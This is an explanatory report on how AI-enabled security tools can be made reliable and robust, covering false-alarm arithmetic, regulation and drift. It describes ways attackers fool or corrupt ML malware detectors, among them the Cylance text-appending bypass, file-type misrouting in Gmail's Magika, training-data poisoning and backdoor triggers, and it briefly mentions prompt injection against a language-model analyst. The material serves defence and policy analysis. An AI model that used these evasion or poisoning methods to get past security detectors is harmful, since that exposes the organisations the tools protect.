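# Integrity, reliability and resilience of AI-enabled cybersecurity systems as a regulatory objective

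## What are AI-enabled security tools, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI-enabled security tool is a product or service that uses machine learning or a language model to detect, analyse or respond to cyberattacks. Examples include antivirus software that uses a trained model to score files, and a service that monitors a company's logins and locks accounts that show unusual activity. Organisations buy such tools largely because there is more data than people can read. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) gives Microsoft's internal figure of up to 232 security incidents a day at one organisation, 51% of which nobody ever resolves.

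A rule about these tools can require that they be secure as software, so that outsiders cannot tamper with them and their makers fix the flaws that researchers find. It can also require that they keep catching attacks. A tool can meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, a malware scanner with no known vulnerability may still miss half of this month's malware, and one that misses almost nothing may accept a forged update. Words such as "integrity", "reliability" and "resilience" can refer to either requirement, so what a rule requires depends on how it defines them.

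The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), between securing an organisation's AI systems and using AI to defend the organisation. A security tool with a model inside involves both tasks, because it helps defend the organisation and must itself be secured. The project is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies' 2026 documents use for what they earlier called artificial intelligence.

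### The main kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier | A file | A score for how likely the file is to be malicious |
| Network intrusion detector | Records of traffic between machines | An alert on a suspicious connection |
| User-behaviour detector | Logins, file access and other account activity | A measure of how far the activity departs from that account's habits |
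| Alert sorter | Alerts from other tools | A ranked or grouped queue |
| Language-model analyst | Alerts, logs and threat reports | A written finding with evidence and suggested steps |
| Automated response | An alert or a finding | An action, such as blocking a file or cutting off a laptop |

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) compares the two basic designs for network intrusion detectors. A misuse-based detector compares traffic with signatures of known attacks. Its alerts on those attacks are usually right, but it misses new variants. An anomaly-based detector models normal traffic and flags departures from it. It may catch new attacks, but it raises more false alarms because most unusual traffic is harmless.

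User-behaviour detection is an old idea. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes an early technical report in which James P. Anderson describes how to catch an intruder using someone else's account by looking for activity at odd hours, unusually frequent use, and unusual volumes of data or choices of programs and files. Current products apply learned models to much the same signals.

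The last three kinds in the table work on the detectors' output. Megas and colleagues list sifting alerts, suggesting what to do during an attack, and automated lock-down among the uses of these tools. They add that some security teams are experimenting with groups of AI agents that identify attacks, act against them and check one another.

### One file, from arrival to quarantine

Suppose an employee saves a Windows program attached to an email. On a typical system, the endpoint agent, the part of the security tool that runs on the employee's laptop, intercepts the file before it can run and compares it with a list of known malware. It finds no match, so the file goes to the classifier.

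The classifier works on a row of numbers that software computes from the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in full and provides data on 3.2 million files. Each row has 2,568 entries, including the file's size, how random its bytes look (compressed or encrypted content looks very random), the fields of its header, the details of its digital signature, matches against 76 text patterns, and 88 kinds of warning that appear when a malformed file does not parse properly. The trained model then adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to convert the row into a single score.

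A tool that scores files needs a threshold above which it treats a file as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also stops more harmless programs. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless files, the model that Joyce and colleagues trained flagged 94.48% of malicious ones.

If this file's score is above the threshold, the agent blocks the file and moves it into quarantine, an isolated store where it cannot run. The agent also sends an alert to the security operations centre, the team that monitors the company's systems. An alert sorter there may group this alert with others from the same laptop into one incident.

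A language-model system may then investigate the incident. Freitas and Gharib describe one that Microsoft runs for tens of thousands of customers. It collects the surrounding events into a timeline and generates possible explanations, including harmless administrative work. It then looks for evidence for and against each explanation in two rounds, and issues a new alert if it finds malicious activity that the first alerts missed. The median investigation takes 28 minutes, and the median cost of model use is about two dollars. If the finding is serious, an automated response might disconnect the laptop or reset the employee's password.

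An error at the threshold affects the steps that follow. If a harmless program scores above the threshold, the employee loses a working tool and an analyst loses time. If a malicious program scores just below it, the program runs, and none of the later steps begins unless another detector notices what the program does next.

### An opponent who chooses the inputs

AI-enabled malware detectors have to work against people who are trying to fool them. Malware authors alter a malicious file until a detector classifies it as harmless (evasion), and they may also try to corrupt the data used to train the next model (poisoning). A model that reads medical scans can also be wrong, but tumours do not change their appearance to get past it. Fraud detectors and spam filters face the same kind of opponent as malware detectors, while most other AI systems do so only occasionally.

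The problem grows when the tool reads text. Security logs contain file names, email subjects and web addresses, and an attacker can write any of them. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that an attacker may control the inputs to Microsoft's analyst. They describe safeguards against prompt injection, in which a language model mistakes text placed in its input data for an instruction.

Security tools also tend to hold high privileges. A tool needs power over every program on a machine to be able to stop any of them, and endpoint products have long run part of their code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole machine. Besides the risk of wrong answers, someone who takes control of such a tool may gain control of the computers it guards, and a faulty update can disable them even without an attacker.

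### Four properties that come apart

The usual starting point for definitions is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes much of its wording from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but this does not affect the definitions below.

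**Reliability** is an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a stated period and in stated conditions. An inspector can test a claim that a scanner is reliable only if the claim specifies the required performance, the period and the conditions. For the malware classifier, the required performance might be detecting 94% of malicious files with a 1% false alarm rate. The period might be twelve weeks, because Joyce and colleagues trained on one year of files and tested on files from the next twelve weeks. The conditions are the kinds of file in their collection.

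**Robustness** is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". For a security tool, those circumstances must include inputs that an attacker chooses. Joyce and colleagues assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had flagged at first. Their model is fairly reliable on ordinary malware but much weaker on this set. Given one malicious and one harmless file at random, it gives the harmless file the higher maliciousness score about once in 320 pairs when the malicious file is ordinary, and about once in 22 when it comes from the challenge set.

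It is not obvious whether a security tool's reliability includes its performance under attack. NIST describes reliability as correct operation under the conditions of expected use, and it discusses adversarial inputs and poisoned data separately, under security and resilience. That division makes sense for a system that forecasts electricity demand, but a malware scanner is expected to operate under attack. A scanner that fails against evasion is unreliable if attacks count as expected use, but if they don't, its maker can report reliability figures from files that nobody tried to disguise. If a law uses NIST's definition without saying whether attacks count, both readings remain possible.

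The ISO/IEC vocabulary keeps two definitions of **integrity** because different domains need them. Under the first, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authorisation since their creation, transmission or storage. The second defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. Applied to a detector, the first definition requires secure software, meaning that the model, its data, its updates and its outputs are as their authorised makers left them. The second comes close to requiring that the outputs be right, which would make every missed attack a failure of integrity. The first is more useful because accuracy and reliability already cover the second.

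**Resilience** is the ability to withstand an adverse event, degrade gracefully when some loss of function is unavoidable, and return to normal. Under definitions in NIST's glossary, the event may be a deliberate attack, and an information system should keep operating during one, even in a degraded state. Resilience is a property of the organisation as much as of the tool. A company with a second detector and a rehearsed way to restore its laptops can survive the failure of a scanner that has no fallback of its own.

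A malware scanner can have integrity, reliability or resilience and still lack one of the others. Its files may exactly match the vendor's signed release, which gives it integrity, while the model inside is two years old and has become unreliable because of drift, the change over time in the data it meets. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, the scanner has lost its integrity but can still pass every ordinary test. Another scanner may be resilient enough to restart within a minute of any crash, yet miss a third of new malware. A scanner that reliably catches nearly everything for a year still lacks resilience if a bad update stops the laptops it runs on and nobody can reverse the update remotely.

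### Why rare attacks make false alarms decisive

Three numbers describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of malicious events that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and it most directly affects the analyst who reviews them. Precision depends partly on the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, which the detector's maker does not control.

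A company's systems might record 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag 99 of the malicious events, but also about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Even with these seemingly excellent rates, an analyst who opens an alert at random would have slightly less than a 1% chance of finding an attack.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

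precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For half the alerts to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. Since 1 − *b* is very nearly 1, the false alarm rate *f* must fall to about *b* × *d*, which here is about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the detector's current rate.

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
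| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

Improving the detection rate barely helps, because even a perfect rate would add only one true alert. Overall accuracy is misleading, because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of these events correctly.

Axelsson illustrated the argument with a small installation that has a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught everything, and 58% if it caught 70%. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". Axelsson assumed these frequencies rather than measured them, and doubted that any detector of the time could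 reach 1 in 100,000 while still catching half of all intrusions. The formula holds whatever technology the detector uses.

The share of files that are malicious also affects how many of a model's alerts are correct in a benchmark. Half the files in Joyce and colleagues' test set are malicious, so with a detection rate of 94.48% and a false alarm rate of 1%, about 99% of the model's alerts are correct. If one file in a thousand were malicious, the same rates would mean that about 9% of alerts were correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

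False alarms are an even greater problem when monitoring network traffic. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) presents a neural network that lowers the false alarm rate on a benchmark from about 5.5% to about 2%. On a network with 50,000 flows an hour (a flow is a record of one exchange between machines), false alerts would drop from 2,750 an hour to 1,000. The paper calls this the difference between an overwhelmed team and a functioning one, which is hard to accept because 1,000 false alerts an hour is still one every 3.6 seconds.

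Measurements from a working operations centre are consistent with the arithmetic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day there, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were real attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. The centre's precision is therefore about 27% if failed attempts count as true alerts and 0.01% if they don't. Any rule that sets a figure for precision would have to specify whether they count.

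One way to deal with the low base rate of attacks is to filter events in stages, so that each stage passes on fewer events, a larger share of which are attacks. Microsoft's language-model analyst examines only incidents that other systems have already prioritised. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 871 (80.1%) correct. These grades could not provide a detection rate, because customers cannot grade an alert that never appeared. To estimate that rate, Freitas and Gharib hid some of the alerts in ten complex incidents and checked what the system recovered. With a newer model, it found about two thirds of the hidden activity.

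A higher false alarm rate can also be tolerable when a tool checks few items. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For PyPI, the public repository of Python code, the researchers set it to a 0.1% false alarm rate, which produced about two false alerts a day. For a company that used 584 packages, they accepted a 10% rate to reach 90% detection on their test data. The company got 46 false alerts in 37 days, a few minutes' work each day. A single legal ceiling on false alarm rates would be either too strict for the company or too lax for a network monitor.

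### Product, test and organisation

A rule meant to make these tools reliable can apply to the product, its testing, or the organisation that uses it.

Rules on the product bind its maker. They suit software security well, because whether an update is properly signed doesn't depend on where the customer installs it. They suit detection less well, because precision depends on the customer's traffic and both error rates change with a threshold that the customer may be able to adjust. A maker can promise a detection rate on a named set of files at a named threshold, but it is much harder to promise what the tool will catch at a particular bank next year.

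A tool's measured reliability therefore depends partly on the test. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, examines contradictory comparisons of intrusion-detection algorithms. One ranks random forests, an older method that combines many decision trees, first with 99.9% accuracy, ahead of two types of neural network at 98%. Others rank various types of neural network first. Le attributes the contradictions to differences in how the studies test, which change the results by more than the gaps between the algorithms. If so, a maker who is free to design the test can largely choose the score.

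*HIDBench* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It tests how well language models detect intrusions on individual computers, using two generations of recorded attack data from the US defence research agency DARPA. Between the older and newer recordings, average precision fell from 0.839 to 0.237 on one subset and from 0.781 to 0.071 on another.

A rule about testing could therefore specify the data, the threshold and the base rate, and leave the passing score to the buyer. NIST already recommends pairing every accuracy figure with a clearly defined and realistic test set. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that, at minimum, the detection rate and the false alarm rate must come from the same detector, with the same decision rule, on the same data. Otherwise, a drop in false alarms might mean that the detector is better or that it misses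 more attacks.

The third object is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool. It needs people to read the alerts and a plan for when the tool fails. It also changes the tool after purchase. When a detection rule keeps firing on legitimate activity, analysts write an exclusion to stop those alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that this permanently narrows the rule, whereas sorting alerts leaves it unchanged. An authorised analyst made the change, so the tool still has integrity in the sense that nobody altered it without authorisation. But it may miss an attack that resembles the excluded activity, and an inspector who examined only the vendor's product would not discover this.

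## How do attackers mislead AI detectors, and how far can detectors be hardened?

An attacker can get past a detector without tampering with it by exploiting gaps such as an over-broad exclusion. Trained models have other gaps, which malware authors can find by altering their own files.

### Evasion as a search

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat evasion as a search among altered versions of a program. Let *z* be the malicious program, φ(*z*) the row of numbers that software computes from it, *h* the model's maliciousness score for that row, and τ the threshold for an alert. For a detector with a single score, the attacker looks for a change *T* such that:

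*h*(φ(*T*(*z*))) < τ

Four conditions limit the attacker's search. The attacker must be able to make the change. The altered program must still do its work and must look plausible to an analyst who opens it. The change must also survive any clean-up before the model runs, such as the removal of unused code. No general procedure can establish that two programs behave identically, so in practice "still do its work" means passing a set of tests.

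Much of the research on fooling models began with images, where it is easier to find an input that fools the model. An image model's inputs are the pixels themselves. An attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each input, then adjust every pixel accordingly and still have a picture. With software, many different programs produce the same row of input numbers, and many rows correspond to no working program. An attacker who knows which row would fool the model still has to build a program that produces it, and each change to the code tends to alter other numbers as well.

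Malware authors have more freedom, though, in how much they can change. An altered photograph must look the same to a person, so the changes have to be small, but people don't normally look at a program's bytes. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes preserving the program's function as a hard constraint and limiting the amount of change as a soft one. An attacker can double the size of a file if it still runs. Defences borrowed from image research often assume small changes, which makes them weaker against malware.

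The search is practical despite the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues automated it using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, and evaded both a well-known classifier and a version of it that other researchers had hardened. Generating each altered app took a few minutes on average.

Attackers can evade malware scanners by misleading another model in the system. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study done with Google's permission, showed that small changes to a file could make Magika mistake its type and send a malicious document to the wrong scanner. Testing the document scanner alone would not have revealed the problem.

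### The Cylance bypass of 2019

The best-documented attack on a commercial product targeted CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, announced that the model was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's program files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Skylight's researchers found that adding text from the game to almost any malicious file lowered its score. The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to Skylight's results quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

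Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass" and said the attack succeeded 50% of the time in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gives both Cylance's figure and a reported rate of about 85% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

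Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and sent customers an automatic patch on 21 July. The patch added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the most easily manipulated features. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text that Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find, but judged that attackers could almost certainly still bypass the detector by manipulating the remaining features. It did "not expect an easy solution", because the flaw reflected a general weakness in machine learning.

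The notice treats the detection failure as a vulnerability, with a number, a patch date and a vendor statement, but it lists no entry in CVE, the public catalogue that most organisations use to track software flaws. Neither of the two kinds of requirement clearly covers the case, because no outsider had altered Cylance's software, and a duty to fix known vulnerabilities would cover the bypass only if "vulnerability" includes a predictable blind spot in a model.

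### Poisoning and backdoors

Detectors need a steady supply of labelled examples, and much of it comes from outside the vendor. Customers' machines upload suspicious files, and researchers and companies submit others to shared services such as VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus products. Those products often supply the labels. For example, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) counts an Android app as malicious if at least two products on VirusTotal flag it. Anyone who can submit files, or influence how other products label them, can influence what the next model learns.

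An attacker might use this access to make a model generally worse, and gets another chance each time the model is retrained. If enough harmless files in the training data contain the features of a malware family, training will give those features less weight, and the model may miss the family or raise more false alarms. A detector that learns what is normal from a customer's own activity has a similar weakness, because an intruder who is already inside contributes to the record of normal behaviour.

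A backdoor is a more selective attack that makes a detector pass malware containing an unusual feature, called the trigger. The attacker gets the trigger into training files labelled "harmless", and the model learns to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless. A buyer who measures the detection rate will not find the backdoor unless the test includes the trigger.

It isn't clear whether poisoning violates integrity, because the attacker may have submitted genuine files through a channel that the vendor opened for submissions. A digital signature on the resulting model proves that the vendor released it, but not that the training data were sound. A rule on integrity would cover poisoning only if it addressed where the training data came from and who could influence their labels, as well as what happened to the data in storage.

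Defences against evasion do not solve the problem of poisoning. Herzog and colleagues' detector resists a broad class of evasion attacks, but they say that its design does not prevent poisoning.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer alters files to fool the model, adds them to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the model, usually many times. The model should get better at resisting changes like those it was trained on, and tests can measure how much it improves, but the method gives no guarantee.

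Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika, which identified file types with 99% accuracy beforehand. Training against attacks that altered up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files to 97%, and training against 15-byte attacks reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that altered more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time. A service that scans billions of emails would misidentify many more files after even a two-point drop in accuracy.

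Google therefore deployed another defence, which scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, so that an attacker who practises on the public version of Magika learns little about the private one. In tests, an attacker with considerable computing power had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. But someone with full access to the system could still fool the model, so the detector's robustness now depends partly on ordinary software security to keep the key secret.

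*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) reports better results from adversarial training on Windows malware. About 95% of attacks failed, with no loss of detection on unaltered files. But the same toolkit produced both the altered training files and the test attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would resist an attack that the developer did not anticipate.

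Defences have repeatedly looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted, mostly for image models, and got around seven. Some defences made the gradient hard to compute, which stopped the standard attacks but didn't make the model harder to fool. This is why researchers also look for defences whose robustness they can prove.

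### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier makes one kind of evasion impossible. Adding content to a file can raise its maliciousness score or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. If *S* is the set of features in a program and *o* is whatever the attacker adds, then:

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

A detector would have stopped the Cylance bypass, which only added text, if adding harmless material could never bring a malicious file's score back below the threshold.

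Monotonicity has to hold for the features as well as the model. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust to a stated set of changes if none of those changes can lower any feature and the model's score never falls when a feature rises. Many common features fail this test, such as the proportion of a file's text made up of a particular byte, which an attacker can lower by adding other text. They also prove the converse, that any detector robust to a set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic model working on suitably transformed features. The proof shows that such a transformation exists, but not how to find one that also separates malware from harmless programs well.

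To build a detector with a guarantee, they chose 40 features that an attacker without the program's source code would find hard to lower, such as how many sections the file has and how many functions it imports. They trained several models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs. They ran eight attacks against each model, using 200 malicious files that the model had correctly identified. The table compares some of the results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one.

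| Features and model | AUC | Files that resisted every attack | Proof of robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard features, boosted decision trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | No |
| Standard features, monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | No |
| 40 chosen features, random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | No |
| 40 chosen features, ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% | No |
| 40 chosen features, monotonic decision trees | 76.2% | 100% | Yes |
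| 40 chosen features, monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | Yes |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% | Only for changes known in training |

The guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy. The monotonic trees with the chosen features misordered about one pair of files in four, compared with one in 40 for ordinary trees with standard features. These figures are based on AUC, which does not show how much malware a model would catch at a false alarm rate that a company could tolerate, so the practical loss could be larger or smaller than they suggest. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about source code, because a malware author who can rewrite the program may be able to lower feature values that an outsider cannot.

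The ordinary neural network with the 40 features also resisted every attack, although nothing in its design guarantees this. On a test that measures only the share of failed attacks, it would score the same as the two models with a proof.

ERDALT, the paper's other design, tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by learning which features to combine. For example, if an attacker can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of each function changes but their total does not, so the total is safer to use. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks and passes them to a monotonic model. It is provably robust if the developer knows how every available change affects the features. In practice the developer has only a sample of these changes, so the paper describes ERDALT as empirically robust rather than certified.

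Loss of accuracy is an old problem for monotonic detectors. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an earlier one caught 62% of malware in a test that kept more than 1.1 million files in the order they had appeared. Accuracy falls because additions to a file can never lower its score, so the detector cannot use even genuine evidence that a file is harmless. If it flags a malicious app, it must also flag every harmless app that contains all the same features.

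Herzog and colleagues have reduced this drawback. Many detectors add up the contributions of all the features in an app, so a large amount of harmless content can outweigh a little malicious content. Their model instead takes the strongest signal of each kind, which added content cannot weaken, and combines these signals using weights that are never negative. It also reads every text feature in the app, including ones that first appeared after training, whereas the older detectors in the comparison use a fixed list of 10,000 features.

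The researchers trained the detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They measured performance with F1, a score that combines precision and the detection rate. The monotonic model scored 38.4%, and the same design without the monotonic constraint scored 48.1%, so the constraint lowered the score by about a fifth. Older types of monotonic detector scored 23% to 65% lower than their unconstrained versions. The researchers then simulated five kinds of attack that add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps. None of these attacks evaded the monotonic model, even when the attacker knew everything about it.

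The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues say that defending against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features while keeping the program working is an open problem.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing protects against a limited number of removals and replacements, as well as additions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to malware. The system makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes most of the bytes from each copy, runs the model on what is left, and takes a vote. Training the model on such fragments enables it to classify them.

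The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose the system deletes each byte with probability *p*, and an attacker replaces *r* bytes. A replaced byte can affect a copy only if it survives. All *r* of them disappear with probability *p* to the power *r*, and in those cases the altered file gives the same result as the original. If a share μ of the copies originally voted "malicious", the share after the attack is therefore at least:

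μ − (1 − *p*ʳ)

The verdict holds as long as this is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound applies when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes.

With *p* at 99.5%, the model reads an average of one byte in 200. Under a simple majority vote, the guarantee covers 101 edits if 90% of the copies vote "malicious" and 138, the maximum, if all of them do. Developers can extend the guarantee by deleting more bytes, which makes the model less accurate, or by requiring fewer votes for a malicious verdict. The second method raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same overall accuracy.

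The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. On one built from public sources, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, with a median guarantee of 137 bytes. For 91% of the test files, the verdict was both correct and guaranteed against any 128 edits. On a dataset from VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with a median guarantee of only 22 bytes, and to 86.9% with one of 68 bytes. The method also needs about a thousand runs of the model for each file, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because the system estimates the vote from a sample of copies.

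The main limitation is the number of edits the method can certify. A median guarantee of 137 bytes covered about 0.06% of a file, and malware authors can change far more than that. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried made more edits than the method could certify. Smoothing still gave the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks, but beyond the certified distance this is a test result, not a guarantee. The certificate also guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so if the model already classifies a malicious file as harmless, edits within the certified distance will not correct the mistake.

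### Network intrusion detectors

Changing the numbers that a network detector analyses may not correspond to anything an intruder could do. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of model on more than 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. Each record was described by 30 numbers, such as packet sizes and timings, and the attacks shifted these by 0.01 to 0.1 on a standardised scale. One attack computed the gradient once, and a stronger one repeated the calculation 40 times.

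| Model | Accuracy without attack | One-step attack, 0.01 | Repeated attack, 0.01 | Repeated attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The random forest was the most accurate model without an attack, but the smallest attack made it the least accurate. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cut-offs in the forest's decision trees, where a tiny change to a number near a cut-off can send a record down a different branch. They recommend what they call a convolutional neural network (CNN), although the model they describe consists of ordinary fully connected layers.

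The results show that accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to robustness, but they do not show how easily an intruder could evade these models, because the attacks changed the numbers directly without producing any network traffic. One of the 30 numbers is a code for the network protocol, which real traffic cannot change by a hundredth of a unit, and the paper acknowledges that the attacks would produce broken packets. It tests no defences. It reports "certified robustness metrics", but calculates them from the average distance between records of the same type and concedes that they are estimates rather than guarantees. A regulator who accepted the word "certified" without checking for a proof could mistake such a score for a guarantee like Huang and colleagues'.

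### What real attackers do

Researchers designed most of these attacks, and many practitioners doubt that criminals use anything like them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have reasonably given defences against gradient-based attacks low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

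The objection is strongest for network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an intruder normally has no copy of the model and no way to test traffic against it, and argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that regular retraining makes the attacker's task even harder. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and notes that some attackers were academics without malicious intent, and that some other attacks would not have achieved a real criminal's goal.

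However, the evidence can miss successful evasions, because they raise no alert and a victim who finds the malware later rarely learns how its author prepared it. The phishing sample has the same problem. It includes only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would omit any that the detector confidently passed as harmless.

The rarity of gradient attacks isn't evidence that detectors are robust, because simpler methods can also work well. Skylight's researchers got past Cylance by adding text. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector added random fragments of harmless apps to malware that the non-monotonic detectors had caught. On average, 62% of that malware then evaded them. Full knowledge of the model raised this to 96%.

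A mathematical attack is sometimes easier than learning how to hide malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. Nasr and colleagues say this was true of Gmail, because Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so an attacker could practise on the public copy.

A mandatory robustness test should begin with attacks that take little effort, including random additions and old tricks, and measure how much working time and how many attempts the attacker needs. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the teams in first and third place relied only on their own expertise. The test should also cover the whole product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as layers that an attacker must get past in turn, so a weak model may matter less than testing it alone would suggest. At Gmail, however, the weakness was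 in the connection between layers.

A rule that requires a particular defence is harder to justify. Without attacks, Herzog and colleagues' monotonic detector scored almost ten points lower than its unconstrained version. When the researchers disguised every malicious app and let analysts label 400 apps a month for retraining, the monotonic detector stayed at 38.4%, while the unconstrained one fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how persistent the attacker was. Which detector catches more malware therefore depends on how many attackers disguise their files, and nobody has measured that reliably.

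Another problem with a fixed pass mark is that vendors can train against a known test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow over the past decade even on simplified robustness problems, often because the evaluations were not rigorous. The CERT Coordination Center advised vendors to test their products with published attack toolkits, which is a sensible minimum. A stricter rule could let testers adapt their attacks to the product. It could also require the vendor to state which changes its robustness claim covers, whether the claim rests on a proof or on failed attacks, and how much the defence reduces detection at a fixed false alarm rate.

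## Why do detectors get worse after release?

A detector that withstands every attack in a pre-release test will still lose accuracy as the files and traffic it analyzes change. This is called drift, and it happens even if no attacker has studied the product.

### What changes

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury et al., 2020) distinguishes three kinds of change in the data, where *x* is a file's features and *y* is its true label, malicious or harmless. The distribution of features, P(*x*), may change, for example when apps start to use a new Android function. The proportion of malicious files, P(*y*), may change because malware becomes more common. The link between features and labels, P(*y* | *x*), may change when a new malware family looks just like ordinary apps in the features the detector reads, so that features which used to indicate a harmless file now also belong to malware.

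Strictly speaking, only the third kind is "concept drift", but security researchers usually apply the term to all three because it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a detector's errors. The difference matters in practice because a vendor can notice a change in the inputs by comparing this month's files with the training data, but may not notice a change in what the features mean until an analyst examines the files and finds the detector's mistakes.

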